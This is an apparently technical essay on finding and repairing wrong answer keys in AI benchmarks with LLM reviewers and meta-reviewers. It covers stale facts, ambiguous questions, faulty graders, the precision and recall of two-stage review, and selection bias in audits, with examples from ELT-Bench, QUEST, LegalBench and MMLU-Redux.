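A reviewer can sometimes prove a key wrong without being able to establish the right answer. One ELT-Bench column should contain 1 for posts by "the most influential user" of a website and 0 for all other posts. Zanoli and colleagues tried five plausible meanings, such as the user with the highest reputation or the most posts, and none reproduced the stored column. The stored column matches only if the most influential users are two people with a reputation of exactly 995, who rank about 306th, while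 the highest reputation is 87,393. A near match would not be evidence for a meaning, because only 56 of the 91,966 rows contain a 1, and a column of zeros would agree with 99.94% of them.

The auditing model proposed new values for all 30 columns of this kind. Three data engineers then wrote their own queries without seeing the proposed or stored values. On average, two engineers agreed with each other on 57.8% of the columns, and an engineer agreed with the model on 36.7%. Zanoli and colleagues therefore removed the 30 columns, out of 2,494, instead of replacing the stored values with new ones that might also be wrong. The engineers' disagreement suggests that many of these columns were ambiguous, in addition to having wrong stored values.

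### An over-restrictive answer set

An over-restrictive answer set omits some correct answers. The answers it lists may all be correct, so a reviewer has to look for missing ones.

In the simplest kind of omission, the key lacks an alias. If the key is "Mumbai", exact matching rejects "Bombay" until someone adds the older name. An alias must identify the same thing in context, so "Congo" is a risky addition because it can mean either of two countries.

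Unstated units cause larger losses. An ELT-Bench column described only as "The GNP growth rate of the country" gives Aruba's rate as a percentage, 4.41, where the agent wrote it as a decimal, 0.0441. All 178 values in the column differed by a factor of exactly 100, which shows that the agent used the right formula, yet it got no credit. Zanoli and colleagues changed the grader to accept both forms. This lets researchers rescore old responses, but the grader can no longer catch a real error by a factor of 100. Adding "in percent" to the description would be better if there is money to run the models again. One run of this agent on ELT-Bench took more than two days and cost $343.

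If a question doesn't say how far to round, the key needs a tolerance no wider than rounding requires. A tax task in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, accepts amounts within about 10% of the key. On a tax bill of $259,487, an answer $25,000 too high would pass.

Equivalent forms of an answer include "true" and 1, or a fraction and its decimal. A blank cell and a zero are harder to judge, because they may be interchangeable in a count of matches won but not in a temperature reading. When the same harmless difference appears in many items, changing the marking rule is better than adding a variant to every key. A variant that affects only one item, such as an alias for a city, belongs in that item's key.

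Incomplete answer lists are the hardest to repair. The questions in QUEST, a set of searches with several answers each, came from combinations of Wikipedia categories. A film can be missing from the key just because nobody put its page in the right category. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* describes a revision of the key for 100 of these questions, in which people checked each candidate answer against the supplied extracts, the full Wikipedia page and sites such as IMDb. The results suggest that a third or more of the apparent errors in earlier tests came from wrong or debatable keys.

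The reviewer can prove that a list is incomplete by naming one answer that the key lacks and giving evidence that it meets every condition in the question. Proving that a list is complete means ruling out every other candidate. For example, the revised key for "Gene DeWeese novels" has three titles. DeWeese wrote others, but only the 328 books and films in the supplied collection count. Checking all of them against 100 questions would take 32,800 judgments, which is feasible for a model. The same check would take more than 32 million judgments on the full QUEST collection, which has 325,505 pages, and the number of candidates on the open web is practically unlimited.

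Checking only the answers in the key and those the models gave, as in the QUEST revision, takes far less work. Any answer missing from both stays missing, so the revised list is better but may still be incomplete. A benchmark builder can avoid this problem by asking for three examples instead of a full list, provided the grader can check any example a model might give.

A list can also be too long. The QUEST key for "NBC network original films about ideologies that are set in outer space" wrongly gave *Undercover with the KKK* as the answer. After the revision, seven of the 100 questions had no correct or even debatable answer left. ConditionalQA, a set of questions about official guidance, includes one about who may accompany a worker to a grievance meeting "other than a colleague and her trade union representative", but the key lists both. Xiao and Cai found the same policy and scenario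 paired with a question that lacks this exclusion, for which the longer list is correct. A reviewer that compares the key only with the policy would approve both lists.

### A stale fact

SelfAware, a question set from 2023, asks for the most populated country in the world, and its answer key lists China. India has since overtaken China, so a model with current knowledge is marked wrong.

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common such keys are in five sets of factual questions. A model first picked out the time-sensitive questions, those whose factual answers can change. A search system looked up current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, and a model judged whether each answer stated the same fact as the key. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

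| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Share of these where key and search differ | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

These figures are probably too high. When people checked 105 of the search results, they judged 89.5% of them accurate. A wrong search result will usually differ from the key, so search errors could account for about ten percentage points in the middle column. A key that was never correct would also count as a difference. The BoolQ figure is especially doubtful because BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, and even random answers would differ from the key only about half the time. The paper also gives the same percentages, 63.78% and 24.19%,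 for Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the time-sensitive questions in BoolQ and Natural Questions. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Outdated answer keys penalize models for giving current answers. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, compared with 9% to 15% for the older Llama-2-7B.

To prove a fact is stale, a reviewer needs a dated source for the new answer. A source for the old answer helps show that the key was once correct, and if it was, other keys of the same age need checking. The reviewer should also check whether the question is about current facts or a supplied passage. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and Jiang and colleagues found that old passages made models more likely to give old answers. If the task is to read the passage, though, the old answer is correct, and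 the only repair needed is to add "according to the passage" to the question.

#### How a model can "correct" a key that is right

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff, and has no information about later events unless it searches. Suppose a maintainer has already updated the answer to the population question from China to India. A reviewer with a cutoff before India overtook China still answers China and flags the key as wrong. A meta-reviewer with a similar cutoff confirms the flag for the same reason, and the review replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

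*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports a closely related failure in models that mark answers. Researchers replaced the reference answers and told the models to mark against the new ones, but the models tended to rely on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the replacements. When a replacement agreed with a model's own knowledge, the model marked almost as accurately as it did with the original reference. The models could evidently follow the marking procedure, so clearer formatting instructions are unlikely to solve the problem.

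A reviewer whose training cutoff falls after a change can still prefer the outdated answer, because most of its training text may predate the change. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites an experiment on four models that had learned both the old and new holders of various positions. For 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes, the models gave the old name a higher score. Adding one line with the date made the new name score higher in 61% to 81% of those cases. A reviewer's prompt should therefore state today's date, but the reviewer still needs a search for facts it never learned.

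The prompt can also discourage corrections from memory. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), a paper on errors in models' forecasts, includes a fact-checking prompt that could serve as a template. That prompt states that a wrong correction is worse than a missed error and tells the model not to flag a claim from memory unless it is certain. A stricter rule would be sensible for answer keys, requiring a source newer than the key for any flag on a time-sensitive fact.

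*ViAdminShift* stores the answers from before the reform and includes places that the reform left unchanged. To test a reviewer, a maintainer could mix unchanged facts into the items under review and count how many of those facts the reviewer tries to update.

#### Updating the key or dating the question

An updated key can go out of date again, so someone has to check it regularly. FreshQA's maintainers search the web for the latest answers to its questions about changing facts. Rescoring old responses with an updated key is also unfair. A model that answered "China" in 2021 was right but would be marked wrong under the new key.

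The alternative is to put a date in the question, such as "What was the most populated country in the world in 2020?" The answer then stays correct, but the question tests knowledge of the past, and models have to answer it again. Adding a date is usually better for a benchmark that people will use for years without maintenance, but a test of whether models know current facts needs updates.

### An ambiguous or unanswerable question

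A question is ambiguous if careful readers can reach different answers, and unanswerable if it lacks necessary information. One ELT-Bench column is described as the number of matches a football team won "in the 2010 season", but football seasons usually span two calendar years. The agent used 2009/2010 and the key used 2010/2011, and their values matched for only about 40% of teams. The reviewer can prove the ambiguity by giving both readings and the different numbers they produce.

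Zanoli and colleagues left the 32 ambiguous columns unchanged because they think agents need to be able to handle unclear requirements. That would be a fair test if the agent could ask what the user meant, or if the grader accepted every defensible reading. But the answer key contains only one reading and the agent can't ask, so its score depends partly on a guess. Writing "2010/2011 season" would remove the ambiguity in this case.

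Rewording a question can turn it into a different task. RuleArena Airline asks for the total cost of a trip with several bags, some of which travel free. In one case the total is $1,019 or $949, depending on which bags get the free allowance. The key is $949, but the question never asks for the cheapest arrangement. Adding that request leaves one correct answer, but it also requires models to find the best allocation, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

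A program can prove that some questions are faulty by finding identical inputs with conflicting keys. PolicyGuardBench asks whether a recorded series of actions breaks a policy. Xiao and Cai searched it and found 279 groups of identical inputs in which some copies have the key "violation" and others "no violation". In the newer version's test set, any model that always gives the same answer to the same input will be marked wrong on at least 61 questions. The search doesn't show which keys are wrong. The actions are summaries that may omit a detail that distinguished the cases, so a reviewer would need the full records to repair these questions. If the records aren't available, the questions should be removed from the scored set.

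Reworded questions need a full review of their own. Kim and colleagues had a model rewrite 1,662 of their draft questions for various reasons, then audited them again. The rewriting fixed nearly all the earlier failures on correctness, having only one correct option and having only one interpretation. But it introduced 34, 57 and 37 new failures on these criteria, respectively, more than the original number in each case.

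### A marking rule that rejects correct output

In one case from the LegalBench tax task, the key is $259,487 and a model answered $259,487.13. The grader deletes the decimal point before it reads the number, so it reads the answer as 25,948,713 and rejects it.

The rule for accepting answers is also faulty. If p is the model's amount and r is the key, the grader accepts p when

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1.

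The 0.1 added to r prevents division by zero, but when r is 0, the condition holds only if p is between 0.09 and 0.11. An answer of $0 therefore fails, and an answer of 10 cents would pass if the grader didn't also drop the decimal point. Xiao and Cai fixed both faults without changing the answer keys or the responses. The repair raised the number of accepted answers for each of the three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

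The earlier test of submitting a key to the grader would expose the fault with zero, and a variant with cents would expose the other fault. Scores near zero on a task that models should be able to handle are a good reason to run these tests.

In ELT-Bench, Zanoli and colleagues made the grader accept equivalent ways of writing true and false, percentages and missing values, and ignore row order where the task doesn't specify one. Three engineers examined 20 of the columns that only the new grader accepts, and by majority vote judged all 20 equivalent to the reference. On the original benchmark, 46 of one agent's 203 tables passed (22.7%). The new grader alone raised this to 61, removing the 30 faulty columns alone raised it to 50, and both repairs together raised it to 66 (32.5%). With both repairs, a second agent's total rose from 41 to 66. About two thirds of each agent's tables still fail,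 so the benchmark remains hard.

Some grading rules accept wrong output. An office task in TheAgentCompany requires an agent to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but the budget decisions reversed, and the grader gave them full marks. ConditionalQA's grader leaves questions out of the average when a model returns no usable answer. Counting those questions as zero lowered Gemma's score from 58.0% to 47.2%.

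A review that starts from failed responses can't find faults like these, because they don't make any response fail. Its repairs will mostly raise scores, even if the original grader was too lenient as often as it was too strict. Zanoli and colleagues audited only mismatches, although their engineers also looked at 15 columns that both graders accept and found no false matches. The random sample suggested earlier can guard against this bias if it includes accepted responses.

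### Errors inherited from another benchmark

An inherited error comes from material copied from an older benchmark. The GSM8K mistakes described earlier are one example. Land and Bikel also found faulty keys from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in later benchmarks. A benchmark's answers can also be older than its publication date. SelfAware, for example, appeared in 2023 but draws on question sets from 2016 to 2018.

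A question can become unanswerable when a benchmark copies only part of it from another dataset. LegalBench took tax questions and their answers from an older dataset called SARA, but included only selected passages of the law. In one question, the passage lacks the tax rates needed to work out the answer. The key is correct under the full law, so the repair is to restore the missing text.

Errors can also spread within a benchmark. When OpenExempt asks about later steps, it gives models the answers to earlier ones, including the exemption amounts that are too low. Xiao and Cai tested the effect on 69 cases, after adding the missing facts about ownership and eligibility. Haiku answered 50 correctly with the original amounts, 68 with corrected amounts and 69 with none. Gemma answered 65, 64 and 69 correctly. Each model answered each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance,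 but Haiku's gain of 18 with corrected amounts is unlikely to be.

If one benchmark copied an answer from another, their agreement is not independent evidence that the answer is correct. A reviewer that searches the web may even find a copy of the disputed item and cite it in support of the key. The meta-reviewer should trace each source to its origin and count an original and its copies as one source.

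The repair also has to reach every copy of the question, including variants that a program generated from it. This is much easier if each item includes a record of its source. Kim and colleagues publish the source benchmark and item number for every KLEAR question, so when someone corrects a source item, a script can list the KLEAR questions to recheck.

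## The arithmetic of precision and recall in a two-stage check

Correct keys far outnumber wrong ones in most benchmarks, so a check that rarely flags a correct key can still flag more correct keys than wrong ones. Automatically replacing every flagged key with the proposed one could then leave the benchmark with more errors than it started with.

### Precision after one stage and after two

Call a flag true if the key it objects to really is wrong, and false if that key is correct. The calculation needs six quantities:

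- N is the number of items.
- e is the error rate, the share of keys that are wrong before the review.
- h₁ is the reviewer's hit rate, the share of wrong keys that it flags.
- f₁ is the reviewer's false-alarm rate, the share of correct keys that it flags.
- h₂ is the share of true flags that the meta-reviewer confirms.
- f₂ is the share of false flags that the meta-reviewer confirms.

There are Ne wrong keys, and the reviewer flags Neh₁ of them. It also flags N(1 − e)f₁ of the correct keys. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

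P₁ = eh₁ / (eh₁ + (1 − e)f₁)

The meta-reviewer sees only the flagged items. It keeps a share h₂ of the true flags and a share f₂ of the false ones, so precision after both stages is

P₂ = eh₁h₂ / (eh₁h₂ + (1 − e)f₁f₂)

Recall is h₁ after the first stage and h₁h₂ after the second. A second stage can therefore never raise recall, but it raises precision whenever h₂ is greater than f₂. The ratio of true to false flags makes each stage's contribution easier to see:

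true flags / false flags = e/(1 − e) × h₁/f₁ × h₂/f₂

The same arithmetic applies to medical diagnostic tests. In its guidance, the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, calls h₁ the sensitivity of a test and 1 − f₁ its specificity.

The meta-reviewer's two rates apply only to items the reviewer flags, so they can't be measured on ordinary items. The reviewer tends to raise false flags on questions that mislead language models, such as the altered game-show puzzle, and a second model will probably do worse on those questions than on randomly chosen ones.

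### A benchmark with 50 wrong keys

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 50 wrong keys, so the error rate e is 0.05. The reviewer flags 80% of the wrong keys and 10% of the correct ones. That gives 40 true flags and 95 false ones, a precision of about 30%.

The meta-reviewer then confirms 85% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, which leaves 34 true flags and an average of 4.75 false ones. Precision rises to about 88%, while recall falls from 80% to 68%. With a 5% error rate, the answer key starts with 1 wrong answer for every 19 correct ones. The reviewer multiplies this ratio by 8 and the meta-reviewer multiplies it by 17, so the confirmed flags include about 7 true ones for every false one.

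Benchmark users care about how many keys are wrong after the check. The table assumes that the reviewer always proposes the right replacement for a wrong key.

| What the maintainer does | Wrong keys that remain | Correct keys broken | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Applies every flag | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Applies flags that the meta-reviewer confirms | 16 | about 5 | about 21 |
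| The same, but the meta-reviewer confirms 40% of false flags | 16 | 38 | 54 |

In the last row, the meta-reviewer shares many of the reviewer's mistakes. The review repairs 34 keys and breaks 38, which is worse than no review. In this example, the review breaks as many keys as it repairs when the meta-reviewer confirms 34/95, or about 36%, of the false flags. Suppose the meta-reviewer confirms every false flag that comes from a misconception it shares with the reviewer, and 5% of the rest. The review then breaks more keys than it repairs once about a third of the reviewer's false flags come from shared misconceptions. The problem would not be visible in the change log, since the two models agree on every change.

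The meta-reviewer's quality also determines which reviewer improvements are worth making. If the meta-reviewer confirms 5% of false flags, raising the reviewer's hit rate from 80% to 90% removes about four more wrong keys, and halving its false-alarm rate prevents about two false confirmations. If the meta-reviewer confirms 40% of false flags, the higher hit rate still removes about four more wrong keys, but halving the false-alarm rate prevents 19 false confirmations.

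### The effect of the error rate

The same two models perform very differently on benchmarks with fewer or more errors.

| Share of keys wrong | Precision after the reviewer | Precision after both | Wrong keys per 1,000 at the start | If every flag is applied | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 58% | 10 | 101 | 8 |
| 5% | 30% | 88% | 50 | 105 | 21 |
| 20% | 67% | 97% | 200 | 120 | 68 |

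On the cleanest benchmark, the whole two-stage review gains only two keys. On the worst one, even applying every flag would be an improvement.

A precision measured on a benchmark with many errors therefore doesn't carry over to one with fewer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision among the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 of which were invalid. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, its precision would be about 86% if 5% of the questions were invalid and 54% if 1% were. These projections are rough because, in a sample this small, one false flag alongside 30 true ones would put precision at 97%.

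*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* reports rejection rates for two reviewers, although they judged a model's solutions instead of answer keys. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. When it reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the correct ones. gpt-oss-20b, which is from another model family, rejected 56% of the wrong solutions and only one of the 52 correct ones.

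About half the solutions were wrong, so even the self-review had a precision of 69%, compared with 96% for the other model. If only 5% were wrong, the same recall and false-rejection rates would give precisions of about 11% and 61%. The 61% depends heavily on that single false rejection. Of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, 16% were empty or unreadable and were counted as acceptances, which lowered its recall and may have hidden some false rejections.

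### The break-even rule for replacements

So far, every true flag has come with the right replacement. Let r be the share of true flags for which that holds. Suppose a script makes M changes with precision P. It repairs MPr keys and breaks M(1 − P) correct ones. The other MP(1 − r) changes exchange one wrong key for another, which leaves the total the same. Editing therefore reduces the number of wrong keys only if Pr is greater than 1 − P, or

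P > 1/(1 + r)

If every replacement for a wrong key is right, precision has to exceed 50% for the review to reduce the number of wrong keys. If half are right, it has to exceed 67%, and if a quarter are right, 80%. The two-stage review in the example has a precision of 88%, so it helps as long as more than about 14% of these replacements are right. It leaves about 21 wrong keys if all of them are right and about 38 if only half are.

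The question's format sets a floor for r. A yes/no question with a wrong key has only one other answer, so r is 1. With four options, a random choice among the other three is right a third of the time, and at that r, precision would need to exceed 75%.

Models that revise their own answers often do no better than chance. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models received guidance about which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong and corrected between 17% and 37% of them, while random guessing would have corrected 33%. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), models debated each other or checked their own work. When they detected a wrong answer, they replaced it with another wrong one more than half the time in every group of tests with enough data. In the olympiad experiment, 9 of the 32 wrong answers that changed after self-review became right, as did 12 of the 24 that changed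 after review by the other model. To break even at those rates, the reviews would need precisions of 78% and 67%, respectively.

These figures probably understate r for answer keys. The models were replacing answers to questions they had just failed, whereas many wrong keys belong to questions that are easy for models, such as the one about 14 bags of cookies. The meta-reviewer's "both wrong" ruling also raises r by removing some bad replacements.

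The olympiad experiment shows another difference, and this one is worrying. In the self-review, Gemini kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections, and the three correct answers it changed all became wrong. Keeping most of its answers limited the damage, but a script that installs every confirmed key would also install any wrong key that was confirmed.

The rule also assumes that the new answer replaces the old one. If a maintainer instead adds a wrong answer alongside the correct one, the grader accepts both, which usually does less harm than replacing the correct answer.

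### When recall should come first

Precision should take priority when a false flag can directly introduce an error into the key. If people read every flag before anything changes, a false flag wastes some of their time but doesn't damage the key. Suppose an expert needs ten minutes per flag and always decides correctly. Reading all 135 flags in the example takes 22.5 hours and finds 40 errors. Reading only those that the meta-reviewer confirms takes about 6.5 hours and finds 34, so finding the last six errors takes another 16 hours. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the benchmark, but even reading every flag takes far less time than the 167 hours needed to read all 1,000 items.

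*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* favors recall even more in its repair of BIRD. After the first expert corrects an item, a second investigates it again and looks for errors that the first expert and the model missed. Three experts settle any disagreement. The reviewer's flags add to what the experts find themselves, so it makes sense to let the reviewer flag freely.

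Using several reviewers is another way to raise recall. Tu and colleagues compared their models' findings with 24 faults that human experts had corrected. The best single model identified 13 exactly, while the five models together identified 20. But pooling also collects every model's false flags. If two reviewers had the rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, accepting a flag from either would raise recall from 80% to 96% and lower precision from 30% to 21%.

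When people can't read every flag, they may find more repairable errors if they don't rank flags by suspicion alone, because some errors have no clear repair. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated the review of 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to check 144. Ranking answers only by how likely they were to be wrong gave the reviewer about 43 repairable errors. Also considering the severity of the error and how easily the available evidence could correct it raised this to about 102. Under both rankings, nearly all 144 selected answers were wrong. The errors were artificial and the simulation assumed which types are repairable, so the size of the gain may not transfer to real answer keys.

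Recall also matters more when the maintainer removes faulty items instead of rewriting them, because a false flag then removes a sound question but doesn't create a wrong key. Removing all 135 flagged items leaves 865 questions, of which 10 (1.2%) have wrong keys. Removing only the confirmed items leaves about 961, of which 16 (1.7%) have wrong keys. Vendrow and colleagues mostly removed faulty items, although people made the decisions. Of 300 SVAMP questions, they removed 27 and relabelled three.

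Removing flagged questions also distorts scores, because the sound questions flagged by mistake are likely to be the hard ones. Losing 95 of them makes the benchmark easier and raises every model's score, even though the models are no better.

A missed error can be so harmful that even weak flags deserve attention. Suppose a hospital uses a benchmark to choose a system that recommends drug doses, and the answer key marks a dangerous dose as correct. If missing such an error is 20 times as bad as having a pharmacist check a flag, a flag is worth checking whenever it has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being true. The maintainer should suspend the flagged question until it is checked rather than edit it, since a mistaken edit could also introduce a dangerous dose.

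### Estimating recall

A maintainer can estimate recall by planting errors. They take items whose keys experts have checked, change some of the keys in a private copy, and count how many changes the review catches. If it catches 80 of 100, recall on this type of error is probably between 71% and 87%.

The planted errors need to resemble real ones. Almost any reviewer would catch a 14 changed to 5,000. Dropping a minus sign, removing one name from a list or restoring an outdated fact gives a more realistic test. Planting errors also raises the error rate, so precision measured on the altered copy will be higher than on the original.

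Language models can plant errors quickly, but their errors may be unusually easy for other models to recognize. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which plants errors in documents to test AI reviewers, warns that this could overstate recall on the mistakes experts care about. In a manual check, 82.5% of its planted errors were valid. The invalid ones make recall look lower, because a reviewer that correctly ignores a harmless change is counted as missing an error.

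In the second method, people check a random sample of the unflagged items, whose errors were not introduced deliberately. If they find no wrong keys among n items, the 95% upper limit for the error rate among unflagged items is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For 200 items the limit is about 1.5%. The shortcut 3/n gives almost the same number.

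In the example, 1.5% of the 865 unflagged items is about 13 wrong keys. The reviewer found 40, so its recall would be at least 40/53, or about 75%. If another reviewer had found only 10 real errors and left about 990 items unflagged, the same clean sample of 200 would allow for up to 15 missed errors, and recall could be as low as 40%. A clean sample is therefore weaker evidence of high recall when the reviewer found few errors.

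To measure the combined recall of both stages, people also need to check flags that the meta-reviewer rejected. In the example, they could check all 135 flagged items and find the 34 real errors that the meta-reviewer confirmed and the six that it wrongly rejected. Suppose they also find two wrong keys in a sample of 200 unflagged items. At that rate, all 865 unflagged items would contain about nine errors, so the estimated recall is 34/(34 + 6 + 9), or about 69%. Because the sample contains only two errors, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 83%.

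Sampling each group separately saves work. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, work through an invented medical example with 3,000 specimens and two imperfect tests, one of them new. They apply a definitive test to 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results. These 800 tests estimate the new test's sensitivity about as precisely as 1,450 definitive tests on specimens chosen without regard to the earlier results.

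Items that a model selected can't replace a random sample, so the error rate of the document benchmark that Zhang corrected remains unmeasured. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks in a coding benchmark, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 16% of the whole benchmark is therefore faulty (27.6% × 59.4%), but the number of faults in the unaudited tasks is unknown. For the same reason, the 23.8% of checked flags upheld in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* is the precision of the flags, not the benchmark's error rate.

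### Choosing items by one model's failures

If researchers review only the questions one model got wrong under the original answer key and then rescore several models, the new scores can favour that model even when every correction is right.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the answer key is wrong on questions 1 to 10. Models A, B and C each answer 85 of the other 90 questions correctly. A and C are right on questions 1 to 5, but on questions 6 to 10 they give the same wrong answers as the key. B does the reverse. Every model therefore answers 90 questions correctly and also scores 90, because it loses five points for correct answers that the key marks wrong and gains five for wrong answers that match the key.

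The researchers now review the questions that A missed. They correct the keys to questions 1 to 5, but they never look at questions 6 to 10, where A's answers match the key.

| Model | Correct answers | Original score | After a review of A's misses | After a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 95 | 90 |

A gains five points for its correct answers and keeps the five it earned by matching wrong keys. C benefits equally because it shares A's mistakes. B loses the points it gained from the old errors and gets nothing for its correct answers to questions 6 to 10. A's score could not have fallen in this review because A had no points on the questions the researchers examined.

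Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. They use a third test to settle only the cases where a new test and an older one disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because the estimates are biased. In a worked example from the FDA, two tests agree on 211 of 220 people (95.9%). A definitive test agrees with the new test in eight of the nine disputed cases, which raises the new test's apparent agreement to 219 (99.5%). But both tests were wrong about seven of the people they agreed on, so the new test was right about only 212 (96.4%). Settling the disputed cases by coin flip would also have raised the apparent agreement.

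The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues covered only GPT-5.6-Sol's apparent failures on four of its six benchmarks. On a set of 100 questions from PHYBench, that model rose from last of three, with 26.5%, to first, with 90.2%. The rise came mainly from a new grader, which the researchers applied to all three models. The old grader had wrongly rejected correct answers to 40 of the 56 audited questions. However, the researchers also dropped 13 flawed questions after looking for flaws only among GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, and that model's final lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was a single answer out of 348. The choice of questions to audit could easily have decided which model came first.

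Careful annotation doesn't remove this bias. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a benchmark on inferring facts about speakers from their words, deliberately includes many items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels. The main annotators relabelled these items without seeing the model's output, and human experts decided the final labels. This protects the labels from Claude's influence, but Claude still affected which items entered the benchmark, so the paper attaches a caveat to its scores. The bias could even lower Claude's score, since the set contains an unusually large share of its real mistakes.

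Selecting items on which any of several different models disagrees with the key reduces the bias, but it still misses errors that all the models share with the key. The FDA therefore requires checking at least some cases where the two tests agree. In the example with models A, B and C, A matches the key on 90 questions, but the key is wrong on five of them. A random sample of 40 of those 90 questions would include at least one of the five about 95% of the time, and finding it would give the researchers a reason to review the rest.

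## Tests of LLM reviewers on benchmarks whose errors are known

To measure a reviewer's recall as well as its precision, researchers need a benchmark on which experts have checked every item. Such benchmarks are rare because the checking is expensive, so some tests measure only precision. Most tests so far measure the reviewer without a meta-reviewer.

### Expert labels for every question

MMLU-Redux is the set of 5,700 MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues' experts checked, 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether the answer key gave that option. They looked for each question's original source but judged for themselves whether it was right.

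They found errors in 338 of the 5,700 questions (5.9%). Weighting the subjects by size gives an estimate of 6.49% for all of MMLU. Only 1.42% of questions have a plainly wrong key, while 2.47% are unclear. Most of the remaining faulty questions have several correct options or none. A reviewer that only recomputes answers would miss many of these errors.

Error rates varied widely by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions reviewed were faulty, 33 of them because of a wrong key. In one key, the best way to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send army teams to West Africa. Nine subjects, including prehistory, had no errors. Virology makes up only 166 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, so its 57% error rate is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

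The experts' labels are also imperfect. Three annotators labelled the virology questions, and their agreement on which ones were faulty had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In formal logic, kappa was 1. Some of a model's apparent mistakes in virology may therefore be on questions where experts would disagree.

Gema and colleagues then asked four models to classify questions as "ok" or "not ok", using prompts with and without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In another test, they added five passages retrieved from Wikipedia or MS MARCO, a collection of web text. They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3-8B, on about 264,000 questions from other datasets. Half of its training examples were sound, and the rest had planted errors, such as a wrong option letter or an option split in two.

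The table gives some of the best results. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Model | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no examples | Claude 3 Opus | 44.9% | 34.7% |
| Reasoning with examples | Claude 3 Opus | 48.9% | 24.0% |
| Reasoning with examples | GPT-4 Turbo | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 27.5% |
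| Passages from MS MARCO | Claude 3 Opus | 83.9% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | 56.6% | 34.1% |

With retrieved passages, Claude found most of the errors, but its recall and F1 imply a precision of very roughly 17%, or about five sound questions flagged for every real error. The small fine-tuned model did about as well as the best of the much larger models. Gema and colleagues concluded that none of these methods was good enough to produce a high-quality dataset.

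The scores for prompts with reasoning are simple averages over ten subjects, so the three errors in econometrics count as much as the 57 in virology. Converting the percentages back into counts shows that, with examples and reasoning, Claude found 44 of the 57 faulty virology questions but only 37 of the 95 in the other nine subjects.

Some of the figures for prompts without reasoning appear to be mislabelled. College chemistry has 25 faulty questions, so recall must be a multiple of 4%, yet the paper reports a recall of 41.86% for GPT-4 Turbo. That figure matches 18 correct flags out of 43, which would be a precision. If the neighbouring figures are also precisions, Claude's flags were right 89% of the time in virology, where more than half the questions are faulty, and 5% of the time in college mathematics, where 1% are faulty.

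These models date from around 2024, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The test is worth repeating with a current model, but MMLU-Redux has been public since 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on the experts' corrections.

### Using confidence to discard weak flags

A reviewer with low precision can still be useful if something separates its correct flags from its incorrect ones. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's confidence does this, using 640 items from four datasets. Each item pairs a source text with a generated text, and the stored label records whether the two are consistent. In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for US president in 2016, and the label wrongly marks the generated text "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent.

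The researchers ran four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) with four prompts each and averaged the 16 resulting probabilities. Whenever the more probable label differed from the stored one, two of the researchers judged the item independently, without seeing either label, and then discussed any disagreement. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Dataset | Items | Ensemble disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Precision |
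|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 160 | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 160 | 55 | 34 | 62% |
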